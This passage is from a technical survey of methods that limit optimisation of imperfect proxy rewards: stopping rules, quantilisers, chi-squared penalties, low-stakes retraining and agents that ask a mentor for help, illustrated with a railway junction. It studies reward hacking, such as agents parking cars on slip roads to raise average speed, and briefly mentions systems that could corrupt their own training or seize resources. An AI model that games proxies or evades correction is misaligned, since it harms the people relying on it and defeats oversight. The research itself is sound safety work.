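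Maier and colleagues hold that avoiding the harmful regime requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. The earlier example with a normal error contradicts this. The error there had three times the variance of true utility, yet more optimisation pressure kept helping. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying results cover only particular families of distributions.

Even if nobody can write the goal down, people can still say something useful about the error. They can judge individual outcomes without a formula, and those judgements are evidence, though poor evidence about rare extremes. Limiting capability also requires some such evidence, because a developer who knows nothing about where harm begins cannot tell how large a safety margin is. The developer does not have to find that point, however, as long as the limit is certainly below it.

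### A stopping rule

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive such a limit from a bound on the proxy's error. For environments with finitely many states and actions, they describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps less. Each policy then corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid. Its expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in the solid. Training moves the policy in directions that raise the proxy.

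The proxy's error is measured by the angle between its direction and that of true reward. Suppose the designer knows that this angle is at most θ, where θ is below 90 degrees. If a training step makes an angle φ with the proxy, its angle with true reward is at most φ + θ. The step can lower true reward only if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. The designer can check this, because cos φ is the proxy gain per unit of distance moved, divided by the largest such gain possible in any direction. The rule is to stop before the first step for which this ratio is below sin θ.

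When training always moves in the steepest available direction, the ratio never rises from one step to the next, and stopping there gives the best worst-case result along the path. If the ratio rises again later, the agent may stop too soon but still avoids any decline.

For a single decision at the junction, the frequencies are simply the probabilities of the four settings. Take the earlier proxy whose only error is to score ab at 0.5 instead of 0.7. Its angle to true utility is 14.7 degrees. Starting from the dispatchers, steepest ascent takes three steps:

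| Step | Proxy gain per unit distance, as a share of the maximum | The rule allows the step for θ up to | Expected true utility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the rare crashes | 1.00 | 90° | 0.776 |
| Replace ba, and some of ab, by aa | 0.58 | 36° | 0.865 |
| Replace the rest of ab by aa | 0.44 | 26° | 0.900 |

A designer who knows that the angle is at most 20 degrees can let the agent continue to the best policy. If the designer knows only that it is at most 30 degrees, they must stop the agent after the second step and give up the last 0.035, even though the third step would have been safe.

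If the bound on the angle is correct, no allowed step lowers true utility, so an agent that starts from the dispatchers' policy never falls below baseline value. Its degree of catastrophe, as Marklund and colleagues later defined it, stays at zero. If training starts from a random policy, the same rule guarantees only that the agent does no worse than random.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 states. Without early stopping, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it reduced true reward by about 10 per cent in the random environments and about 44 per cent in grids with a cliff. The median loss in the random environments was only about 0.1 per cent, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the loss there.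 The researchers knew the angle exactly because they had constructed both rewards, but a real designer would not know it.

### Where would the bound come from?

The choice of θ matters for the original junction proxy, which scores the crash at 1.0. This proxy is 97 degrees from true utility, because the angle counts all four settings equally, however rarely the dispatchers use them. No bound below 90 degrees holds for it, so the rule never permits a first step. This forgoes the gain from 0.775 to 0.889 that moderate pressure would have brought, but it also prevents the crash.

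Now suppose an engineer estimates the angle θ from records of a thousand decisions. If those records contain no crash, the proxy matches true utility on every setting the engineer has seen, so the estimated θ is zero. The rule then allows every step that raises the proxy score, and the agent ends up crashing the trains. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of true reward, and warn that if the true angle exceeds the bound, early stopping may do no better than unrestricted optimisation.

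Their theorem is compatible with the pessimism of Maier and colleagues. It assumes a bound on the error across all states and actions, and Maier and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably know such a bound for a general-purpose system. At the junction, an expert could have supplied the bound by looking at only four settings and asking what happens when both trains turn. With 20 switches, the expert would have to judge over a million settings.

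A bound on the angle can also give a great deal of information about true reward. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given one. If every direction of true utility was equally likely beforehand, learning that it lies within 30 degrees of the proxy gives roughly one bit per dimension, or about a million bits for the yard with 20 switches. If the designer already knows that each switch simply has a preferred position, the bound gives at most 20 bits.

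## What does a limit on loss guarantee for a single decision?

The stopping rule needs a bound on the proxy's error in every setting, including settings nobody uses. A bounded-loss criterion instead assumes that people's ordinary behaviour has a low expected loss, which is easier to check. If an agent stays close enough to that behaviour, its expected loss cannot be much larger, even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous.

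Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to build systems that limit optimisation pressure, such as the quantiliser. Jessica Taylor introduced the quantiliser in a 2016 workshop paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's summary, *New paper* (2015), describes a quantiliser based on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The proxy directs it towards good results, and the base distribution keeps it away from strategies that a human would be very unlikely to try.

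### How a quantiliser works

A q-quantiliser ranks the possible actions by expected proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and samples from that fraction. With q = 1, it samples from the whole base distribution. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring action that has nonzero probability under the base distribution.

At the junction with q = 0.7, for example, the quantiliser first keeps the crash (probability 0.001) and then aa (0.6). It fills the remaining 0.099 of the 0.7 with part of ab's 0.25, so it never sets ba. Dividing by 0.7 gives final probabilities of 0.1 per cent for the crash, 85.7 per cent for aa and 14.1 per cent for ab.

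Write p(x) for the base probability of action x and Q(x) for its probability under the quantiliser. Since the quantiliser only discards actions and rescales the rest,

Q(x) ≤ p(x)/q for every action x.

Now let c be any cost function that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_p[c]/q.

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This limit is 10 times for a 0.1-quantiliser and 100 times for a 0.01-quantiliser. The proof assumes only that c is never negative, so the same limit applies to crashes, injuries on the platform, and harms nobody has thought of.

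Taylor also proved that the q-quantiliser has the highest expected proxy score of any policy whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's under every non-negative cost function.

To see why, take a cost function that is 1 for a single action and 0 for all others. The requirement then limits the policy's probability of choosing that action to at most 1/q times the action's probability under the base distribution. Since this holds for each action, the requirement on costs amounts to a cap on every action's probability. The policy with the highest proxy score under these caps is a quantiliser, which fills the best-scoring action up to its cap, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1.

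The theorem assumes that the base distribution is known and that any non-negative cost function is possible, and it concerns the proxy score rather than true utility. At q = 0.1, a policy of always setting aa is within the caps, because its probability of 1 is less than 0.6/0.1 = 6. This policy has a true utility of 0.9, compared with 0.891 for the quantiliser, but the quantiliser ranks higher because its proxy score is 0.901 and the policy's is 0.900.

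### The junction under a loss limit

The table shows what happens at the junction as q shrinks, with the dispatchers' habits as the base distribution.

| q | Probability of a crash | Expected proxy score | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.776 | 0.775 |
| 0.601 | 0.17% | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.901 | 0.891 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.910 | 0.810 |
| 0.0072 | 13.9% | 0.914 | 0.775 |
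| 0.0034 | 29.4% | 0.929 | 0.635 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The row for q = 0.1 is the sharper policy from the comparison of risk measures, and its crash rate is exactly the guarantee's limit. True utility is highest at q = 0.601, where the quantiliser has discarded both slow settings. When q is below about 0.0072, true utility is lower than the dispatchers', and when q is below about 0.0034, it falls under 0.637, the halfway threshold between baseline and orthogonal value.

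*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that adjusting the risk level seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The junction behaves this way, with the proxy score rising in every row and most of the damage coming after q has fallen from 1 to 0.01.

The guarantee depends on how rarely the base distribution causes a catastrophe. Suppose the base distribution chooses among the four settings at random, so that it crashes the trains one time in four. With q = 1/4, the guarantee limits the quantiliser's crash rate to four times 25 per cent, or 100 per cent, so it offers no protection. The quantiliser keeps only the top quarter of settings by proxy score, which is the one setting that crashes the trains, so it crashes them every time, as a maximiser would.

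A designer who uses a model of the dispatchers instead of their true probabilities can run into a milder version of this problem. If the model puts the probability of a crash at 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, a 0.1-quantiliser based on it crashes the trains one time in ten.

For the guarantee to be informative, the loss also has to be rare or small under the base distribution. Suppose the railway counts all regret as loss, including regret from late trains. The dispatchers' expected regret is 0.1254, so a limit of ten times that is 1.254, which exceeds the largest possible regret. For this loss, the guarantee is informative only if q is above about 0.14.

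A bounded-loss criterion therefore needs a base distribution with a known, low expected loss, but the designers do not have to write down true utility or find the setting where the proxy goes wrong. If a railway knows only that its dispatchers cause a crash once in a thousand decisions, it can deploy a 0.1-quantiliser and be sure that the crash rate is at most one in a hundred decisions, even if no engineer has checked how the proxy scores bb.

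A quantiliser with a low limit on loss can rarely do anything very unusual, even if it would be excellent. Suppose people would choose a certain plan once in a million decisions. The quantiliser can have an even chance of selecting that plan only if q is 0.000002 or less, which makes the limit on loss at least 500,000 times the base level.

### When the proxy is too low as well as too high

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks when a quantiliser offers the best guarantee on true utility. He treats true utility as the sum of the proxy score U and a hidden part I that the proxy leaves out. He assumes that people demonstrate the task well enough for the hidden part to average at least −k under their behaviour.

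If the hidden part is never positive, so that the proxy can be too high but never too low, the expected true utility of a q-quantiliser is at least

E_Q[U] − k/q.

No strategy has a better guarantee than the best quantiliser. In one decision per thousand at the junction, the proxy is too high by 1, so k = 0.001. For q = 0.1, the formula gives 0.901 − 0.01 = 0.891, which is exactly what the quantiliser achieves.

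The guarantee weakens quickly if the proxy can also be too low. When the hidden part can be as large as c, the formula subtracts a further c·(1 − q)/q. If c is only 0.1 and nothing else changes, the guarantee for q = 0.1 drops from 0.891 to −0.009, which is worthless because the scale starts at 0. With this c, the guarantee exceeds the dispatchers' 0.7746 only if q is above about 0.45.

This happens because k measures an average, in which hidden benefits can offset hidden harms. The dispatchers' behaviour might include serious harm that goes unnoticed because their other choices do a little unmeasured good. A quantiliser can drop the choices that did the good and make the harmful ones up to 1/q times as frequent.

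Suppose that the detour at setting ba takes train 1 through a village that depends on it for medicine, and that the proxy counts only the delay. The dispatchers set ba in 14.9 per cent of decisions, so the village gets its medicine. The 0.1-quantiliser never sets ba, so the deliveries stop. The limit still applies to the expected harm from the quantiliser's actions, but it does not protect benefits that people were producing without recording them.

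Carey shows that if the hidden part has no limit in either direction, every strategy except copying the demonstrations can do arbitrarily badly. If it has a lower limit but no upper limit, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the proxy or copying the demonstrations, depending on the numbers. A maximiser then loses at most the lower limit, and an imitator at most k. A quantiliser between the two has a worse guarantee than the better of them.

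MIRI reports a similar weakness from Taylor's paper. Quantilisers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. The base distribution may then do well overall but still have a high expected cost, and multiplying that cost by ten is dangerous.

Carey's analysis also explains why other ways of mixing imitation and optimisation can fail. An agent that always chooses the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human behaviour takes that action with probability 1. In the yard with 20 switches, if people use all 1,048,576 settings about equally often, the agent is about a million times as likely as a person to use its chosen setting. If the hidden harm is concentrated in that setting, the agent's expected loss is about a million times the base level.

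He tested quantilisers on three simple simulated tasks where the proxy invites bad behaviour:

- A car had to escape from a valley, but its proxy was how far right it was.
- A one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its proxy was how far it leaned forward.
- A pinball player had to score well without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but its proxy counted only the score.

Carey and others supplied between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations per task. Carey trained the quantilisers to imitate only the best-scoring demonstrations, and compared them with agents that imitated every demonstration and agents trained to maximise the proxy. The maximisers got high proxy scores but low true scores on all three tasks, and the quantilisers beat them each time. On the hopping task, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than imitation. On the other two tasks, the quantilisers did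 somewhat worse than imitation.

The abstract's claim that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks" therefore overstates the results. The results also don't match the theory very well, since only the pinball task meets the condition for the guarantee. Carey points out that the learned policies only approximate a true quantiliser, and that they are learned from samples of the base distribution rather than the distribution itself. With a few hundred demonstrations, discarding most of them leaves little to learn from, which may hurt performance more than the selection helps.

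### Choosing q

Taylor's guarantee holds for any q, so designers need another way to choose q. If they know how much loss the base distribution causes and how much they can tolerate, they can divide the first by the second. For example, if a railway's dispatchers cause one crash per 1,000 decisions and the railway accepts one per 200, it should set q to 0.2. But designers often can't quantify either amount. *Embedded Agency* asks how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable risk, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) lists as an open problem whether a quantilising agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns about its environment.

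Another approach derives q from evidence about the proxy's accuracy. Suppose the designers know that under the base distribution the proxy overestimates true utility by at most k on average. They can then choose the q for which the guarantee E_Q[U] − k/q is highest. At the junction the answer depends on k as follows:

| Limit on average overestimate, k | Best q | What the quantiliser keeps |
|---|---|---|
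| Below 0.0001 | 0.001 or less | Only the crash |
| 0.0001 to 0.12 | 0.601 | The crash and aa |
| 0.12 to 0.376 | 0.851 | Everything except ba |
| Above 0.376 | 1 | Everything |

The true value of k is 0.001, and the second row gives the best possible q. A designer who sets k to 0.1, which is far too cautious, still gets the same q. The trains crash only if the designer believes the proxy is almost perfect.

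An engineer who tests the proxy on a thousand recorded decisions could easily believe this, because the records may contain no crash and the measured error would then be zero. Hoeffding's inequality provides a safety margin. If the overestimate in any one decision lies between 0 and 1, and a thousand independent decisions show none, the inequality gives 95 per cent confidence that the average overestimate is below 0.039. With k = 0.039, the table gives q = 0.601, and the guaranteed true utility is about 0.84, well above the dispatchers' level.

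This is an advantage over the stopping rule based on angles, which could stop at the wrong point when using the same records. The average overestimate weights each setting by how often it occurs, and a thousand records limit how often a large error can occur.

But the margin depends on how large a single error can be. If a crash could be worse than the proxy's estimate by 1,000 instead of 1, the same records would only show that the average overestimate is below about 39. The guarantee would be worthless for every q, and the designers would need many more records or some other reason to trust the dispatchers.

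A more elaborate version of this approach replaces the single proxy with a probability distribution over possible utility functions, learned from examples that people have rated. The designers test the learned distribution on further examples from the base distribution. For each one, they record the surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the learned distribution gave to the true rating. The average surprise plus a statistical margin is a generalisation bound.

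Adding a constant makes the surprise non-negative, so it can serve as the cost c in Taylor's guarantee. For each q, the guarantee then limits how surprising the true ratings can be on average under the new policy, which narrows down what true utility could be. The designers choose the policy that does best under the worst of the remaining possibilities. This policy is often a quantiliser, but it sometimes discards the top-scoring actions as well as the bottom ones, because the learned distribution is too uncertain about them. At the junction, discarding the top-scoring action would avoid the crash.

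The calculation replaces a guess about acceptable risk with a measurement, but people still have to judge true utility correctly on the test examples. The designers can also ignore the result, and may well be tempted to lower q if the calculated value makes the agent too weak to be useful.

### Limits on chi-squared divergence

A cap on how much more likely each action can become is a strict requirement, and other limits on the distance from the base distribution also bound the loss. Chi-squared divergence is the average squared change in an action's relative probability:

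χ² = Σ p(x) · (π(x)/p(x) − 1)²,

where π is the new policy. Its effect on expected cost follows in two steps. First, the change in expected cost can be written as

E_π[c] − E_p[c] = Σ p(x) · (π(x)/p(x) − 1) · (c(x) − E_p[c]).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits this average of a product by the root mean squares of its two factors:

E_π[c] − E_p[c] ≤ √(Var_p(c) · χ²).

Here Var_p(c) is the variance of the cost under the base distribution. A limit on χ² therefore protects well against costs that vary little in ordinary behaviour. Every q-quantiliser has a chi-squared divergence of at most 1/q − 1, so it also satisfies a limit of this kind.

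The table gives the highest crash rate, per million decisions, that each of three limits allows. The middle column is for the original dispatchers, and the last is for dispatchers who crash once in a million decisions.

| Limit on the policy | Base rate of 1,000 crashes | Base rate of 1 crash |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of at most 0.02 | 12,400 | 2,900 |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 0.02 | 5,500 | 140 |
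| No action more than 10 times as likely | 10,000 | 10 |

The limits differ most when the base distribution is very safe. If dispatchers become a thousand times more careful, the cap on probabilities passes on the whole improvement. The chi-squared limit passes on roughly its square root, and the KL limit only cuts the permitted crash rate to about a quarter. (The first two rows are not equally strict for the same number, since chi-squared divergence is never smaller than KL divergence.)

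The chi-squared bound also works for losses with no upper limit, as long as their variance under the base distribution is finite. In the earlier example, the policy that raised a heavy-tailed score from 0 to 15 has a KL divergence of only 0.15 but a chi-squared divergence of about 91,000.

### Reward hacking defined by correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the chi-squared bound to the proxy's error to determine when optimising the proxy is safe. They count an objective as a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation r with true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. They then define reward hacking as getting a lower true reward than that base policy.

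Requiring a proxy to correlate with true reward excludes objectives that nobody would have chosen, such as the exact opposite of true reward. Maximising that objective lowers true reward, but it is not a hacked proxy. Whether an objective qualifies depends on the base policy. The junction proxy qualifies under the dispatchers' policy, where its correlation with true utility is about 0.98, but not under a policy that chooses among the four settings at random, where the correlation is negative.

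In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But an agent that maximises average speed learns to park its cars on the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway then flows freely, while the drivers behind the parked cars never reach the motorway.

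Their main theorem compares a policy π with the base policy. Let G be the gain in expected proxy reward, measured in standard deviations of proxy reward under the base policy. The gain in expected true reward, measured in standard deviations of true reward, is then at least

(1/r) · [G − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and define the error as the proxy minus r times the true reward. The variance of this error under the base policy is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². By the chi-squared bound, the average error can rise by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) under the new policy. Any gain in the proxy beyond that must come from true reward.

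At the junction, the bound is close to the actual improvement. The 0.1-quantiliser has a χ² of about 0.73, and the theorem guarantees that it improves on the dispatchers by at least 0.101. The actual improvement is 0.116. As q shrinks, the guaranteed improvement stays positive until q is about 0.0072, which is also where the quantiliser becomes worse than the dispatchers.

The theorem suggests subtracting a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy reward during training, and giving the penalty less weight when r is high. With the recommended weight, an agent at the junction would crash the trains in 0.43 per cent of decisions and have an expected true utility of 0.896.

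For tasks with many steps, the penalty applies to how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, not only to its choices within each state. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated insulin pump whose proxy includes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step makes almost the same individual choices as the base policy, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that nearly every penalty on choices alone fails to guarantee an improvement in true reward.

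They tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on choices | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
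| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every agent ended up worse than its base policy without a penalty and better than it with the chi-squared penalty. For the chatbot, which makes one choice per prompt, the two ways of measuring divergence coincide. Staying near the base policy limited the gains much more in some environments than in others. The penalised agents achieved about 84 per cent of the improvement gained by training directly on true reward in traffic and 86 per cent in glucose control, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic simulation.

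The table reports each method's results at the penalty weight that performed best on true reward, so it shows what a penalty can do when its weight is chosen well. Designers who could measure true reward well enough to choose the weight this way would have less need for a proxy.

### Where does the correlation come from?

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make this criticism and also sharpen the bound. They consider every true reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and calculate how badly the policy could do under the worst of them. In the same units as before, the gain in true reward is at least

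r·G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²).

The formula has a geometric meaning. The shift from the base policy to the new one has size √χ². A component of size G points towards higher proxy reward, so by Pythagoras the rest of the shift has size √(χ² − G²). True reward rises with the first component at rate r. In the worst case, the part of true reward that the proxy does not capture points directly opposite the rest of the shift. For the 0.1-quantiliser at the junction, splitting the shift this way raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.101 to 0.109.

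Liu and colleagues trained agents to maximise this worst case in the same kinds of environment. Their agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and remained competitive on true reward. Part of the difference arose because the earlier method estimates the divergence with a neural network, which had too little training to detect when the agent entered states that the base policy never visits. Training the network for longer improved the earlier method too.

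Both bounds require a value for r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values of r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control. This method doesn't use the true reward, but a worst case calculated with the wrong r guarantees nothing. Suppose the railway knows its dispatchers' probabilities but estimates r from a thousand records without a crash. The proxy matches true utility in every record, so the estimate is r = 1, the penalty disappears, and the agent crashes the trains. As with k, the designers need a margin for errors they have not seen.

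Neither bound covers states that the base policy never visits, because a correlation under the base policy does not limit true reward there. When an agent entered such states in their tests, Liu and colleagues left those runs out of the worst-case figures and reported separately how often this happened. Their worst-case returns therefore exclude the behaviour for which losses could, in theory, be unlimited.

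## What happens when decisions repeat and some losses cannot be undone?

A quantiliser's guarantee limits the loss from one decision, but a railway must reset its junction for every pair of trains. The dispatchers crash the trains once in a thousand decisions, so over 100 independent decisions their chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. The quantiliser with q = 0.1 crashes them once in a hundred decisions, so its chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

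The guarantee still holds. The expected number of crashes rises from 0.1 to 1, which is the permitted factor of ten. As long as losses add up and no decision affects a later one, the expected total is at most 1/q times the dispatchers'. But if the first crash would close the railway permanently, the chance of making all 100 decisions without a crash matters more, and it drops from 90 per cent to 37.

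### Costs that depend on a whole sequence

Some costs arise only from a combination of decisions. Suppose an emergency brake stops the trains whenever both turn, but overheats and fails if this happens three times in a row. For any given three consecutive decisions, the probability that the dispatchers cause a disaster is 0.001³, or one in a billion. For the quantiliser it is 0.01³, or one in a million, which is a thousand times as high.

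In general, if each action is at most 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, given what has happened so far, then a sequence of T actions is at most (1/q)^T times as likely:

Q(x₁, …, x_T) ≤ p(x₁, …, x_T)/q^T.

Quantilising each of T decisions can therefore multiply the expected loss of the whole sequence by up to (1/q)^T. With q = 0.1 and 100 decisions, that factor is 10¹⁰⁰, so the limit on expected loss is useless even if ordinary behaviour is very safe.

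The agent could instead quantilise once, over whole policies. At the junction, it would take the complete sequences of 100 settings that the dispatchers might produce, rank them by total proxy score, and sample one from the top tenth. Any expected loss, including the loss from an overheated brake, would then be at most ten times what it is under the dispatchers.

At the original junction, this lowers the chance of at least one crash in 100 decisions from 63 per cent to about 12 per cent. But average true utility is about 0.805 per decision, compared with 0.891 for the agent that quantilises each decision, because even the dispatchers' best sequences include many late trains. Quantilising each decision under the same overall limit would reduce true utility further, to 0.783, because it would require q = 0.977 (0.977¹⁰⁰ is about 0.1).

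The gain per decision also shrinks as the sequence length T grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√T. Over 10,000 decisions, an agent that quantilises whole sequences with q = 0.1 improves on the dispatchers by only about 0.003 per decision.

### When no single decision matters much

Repetition also gives a system the chance to learn from its mistakes. *Low stakes alignment*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes when this is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so the system's average behaviour matters only over periods far longer than developers need to gather new data and retrain it. The system may behave badly when it meets unfamiliar inputs, but developers then retrain it on those inputs, and little is lost overall while it adapts.

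The formal version compares the system with an aligned one, which does what its designers want. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and behaves as an aligned system ever after. Let ρ be the largest difference that one output can make to this value, and k the number of steps before new data can influence the system's decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss over T steps, relative to the aligned system, to the order of

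ρ · k · √T.

The total loss is exactly the sum of the losses at each step, because U_t already assumes aligned behaviour later. The value left after one output is therefore the value from which an aligned system would start the next step. For k = 1, standard theory bounds this sum by the order of ρ√T if the system learns by gradient descent (many small corrections) and its loss function is convex, so that every local minimum is a global one. Neural networks' loss functions are not convex, but Christiano expects a similar bound for them, partly because a weak search would also limit the aligned system.

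Late trains fit this description well. The safe settings differ in true utility by at most 0.5, so the bound over 10,000 decisions is about 0.5 × 100 = 50, or 0.005 per decision, up to a constant factor.

The bound is uninformative when a crash closes the railway for good. Such a crash at the first decision loses everything the junction could have provided, which is 0.9T. With ρ = 0.9T, the bound is 0.9T · √T, which exceeds the total value at stake for any T above 1. A system that learns by trial and error discovers that bb is fatal by setting it, and by then the railway has closed permanently.

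Christiano's condition excludes such cases. It also excludes AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, since retraining could not then correct them. He thinks that even in the remaining cases, the world can deteriorate through thousands of small changes if people cannot understand what AI systems are doing. The bound would not prevent this, because it holds only if the training signal reflects U_t, and people who do not understand an output cannot provide such a signal.

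When the stakes are high, Christiano's *learning with catastrophes* measures a system's probability of catastrophe separately from its ordinary performance. An "oracle", rather than a threshold, determines which records of behaviour count as catastrophic. With unlimited access to the oracle, developers could search all possible environments for catastrophes before each episode and train the system to avoid them. A person could be the oracle for a weak system. But a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person, so Christiano wants the oracle to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system it judges.

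### An adviser who recognises a good plan

Nobody can search all possible environments, so several researchers have instead studied agents that ask for help as they go. In Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either choose an action itself or let a human adviser choose it. By watching the adviser, the agent learns which actions are safe without trying the dangerous ones. An earlier version required the best action to be the adviser's most likely choice, but the later one requires only that the adviser avoid irreversible losses and have some small chance of choosing the best action.

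Even this is too much to ask when a disaster is already approaching. Each step of delay adds to the risk, so an adviser who never loses long-term value would have to deal with the disaster perfectly. Kosoy therefore defined catastrophe decision processes, which divide the possible states of the world into three kinds:

- Safe: no catastrophe is approaching.
- Dangerous: a catastrophe may strike at each step, with a small probability δ.
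- Corrupt: the agent can no longer trust its rewards or its adviser.

The agent should move from dangerous states to safe ones without entering a corrupt state. The adviser may make serious mistakes in dangerous states, but not in safe ones. As MIRI explains, such an agent can mitigate catastrophes that the adviser could not alone.

Kosoy's example resembles disarming a bomb with a code of n binary digits. The adviser adds and deletes digits at random, so it takes about 2ⁿ steps to reach the right code. Once the right code is entered, the adviser has a fixed chance of confirming it, and it hardly ever confirms a wrong one. The agent knows that the code is on a short list of candidates, so it can enter each in turn and leave the confirmation to the adviser.

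When δ is proportional to 1/n⁵, the adviser's probability of catastrophe tends to 1 as n grows, while the agent's tends to 0. But the agent's bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so the code must be 16 times as long to halve the bound.

The division of states into safe, dangerous and corrupt serves as the threshold here, without a number. The adviser supplies the safe action by approving a plan. The bomb can go off if the adviser confirms wrong codes, and the agent has no safe way to learn the right code if the adviser never confirms it. The designers must also have included the true environment in the agent's list of possibilities.

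Kosoy has also proposed judging an agent against a policy of always delegating to the human. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* presents a related requirement, which it calls the Hippocratic Principle, and an algorithm meant to satisfy it. In an early sketch of the algorithm, a user regularly reports how likely she thinks she is to finish her task, and by when. The AI system takes over for short stretches. In each stretch, it quantilises over what the user might have done, ranking the options by the estimate she would give at the end. If her behaviour would corrupt those estimates with probability ε in a stretch, the system's would do so with probability at most ε/q, though this risk builds up over many stretches.

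At the junction, always delegating to the dispatchers gives baseline value. With the bomb, always delegating almost certainly leads to an explosion, so an agent could do much better than the human and still be very likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without a list of possible environments. At each of T steps, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's:

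R_T = ∏ μ_t(mentor) − ∏ μ_t(agent).

This regret has to tend to 0 as T grows. A low average per step is not enough, because an average of one catastrophe per million steps still makes a catastrophe likely over a million steps. The share of steps at which the agent asks for help should also tend to 0.

The agent never observes payoffs, so it needs a way to apply the mentor's advice to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means that if the mentor chose an action for one input, taking that action on another input a distance r away changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L·r, compared with the mentor's own action there. In their example, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the assumption fails for a distance based on size alone.

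Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks questions tends to 0, its worst-case regret tends to 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so advice about one section gives no information about another. Suppose there are 30,000 sections, a million steps, 1,000 questions and L = 1. The agent must guess in at least 29,000 sections, and each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 120,000. It guesses wrongly about 480,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2 per cent.

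The positive result therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm follows policies from the class that have agreed with the mentor so far, which limits the number of mistakes. It also asks for help whenever the mentor has not chosen the proposed action on any nearby input, which limits the risk from each mistake.

Ignoring logarithms and constants, if inputs have n dimensions, regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) obtain T^(−1/(2n+2)) for regret and T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for questions, which means fewer questions but slightly more regret. The table gives these powers for a million steps. It omits the constants, so it shows only how the rates depend on n.

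| Dimensions n | 2024: steps with a question | 2024: regret | 2025: steps with a question | 2025: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 37% | 0.14 | 18% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 | 53% | 0.53 |

Both methods are practical only if a few dimensions describe the inputs well. With ten dimensions, the agent asks about most of its decisions and the bound on regret is still above a half.

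The agent asks for help when its situation is unfamiliar beyond a set threshold, which it can apply without knowing true utility. The mentor supplies the safe action and is also the standard against which the agent is judged. Suppose the mentor's actions lead to a crash once in a thousand decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, the mentor's chance of avoiding a crash is about one in 22,000, so even an agent that is certain to crash has a regret of less than 0.0001. Plaut and colleagues accept that the guarantee is trivial in such cases, and suggest that if no reliable mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

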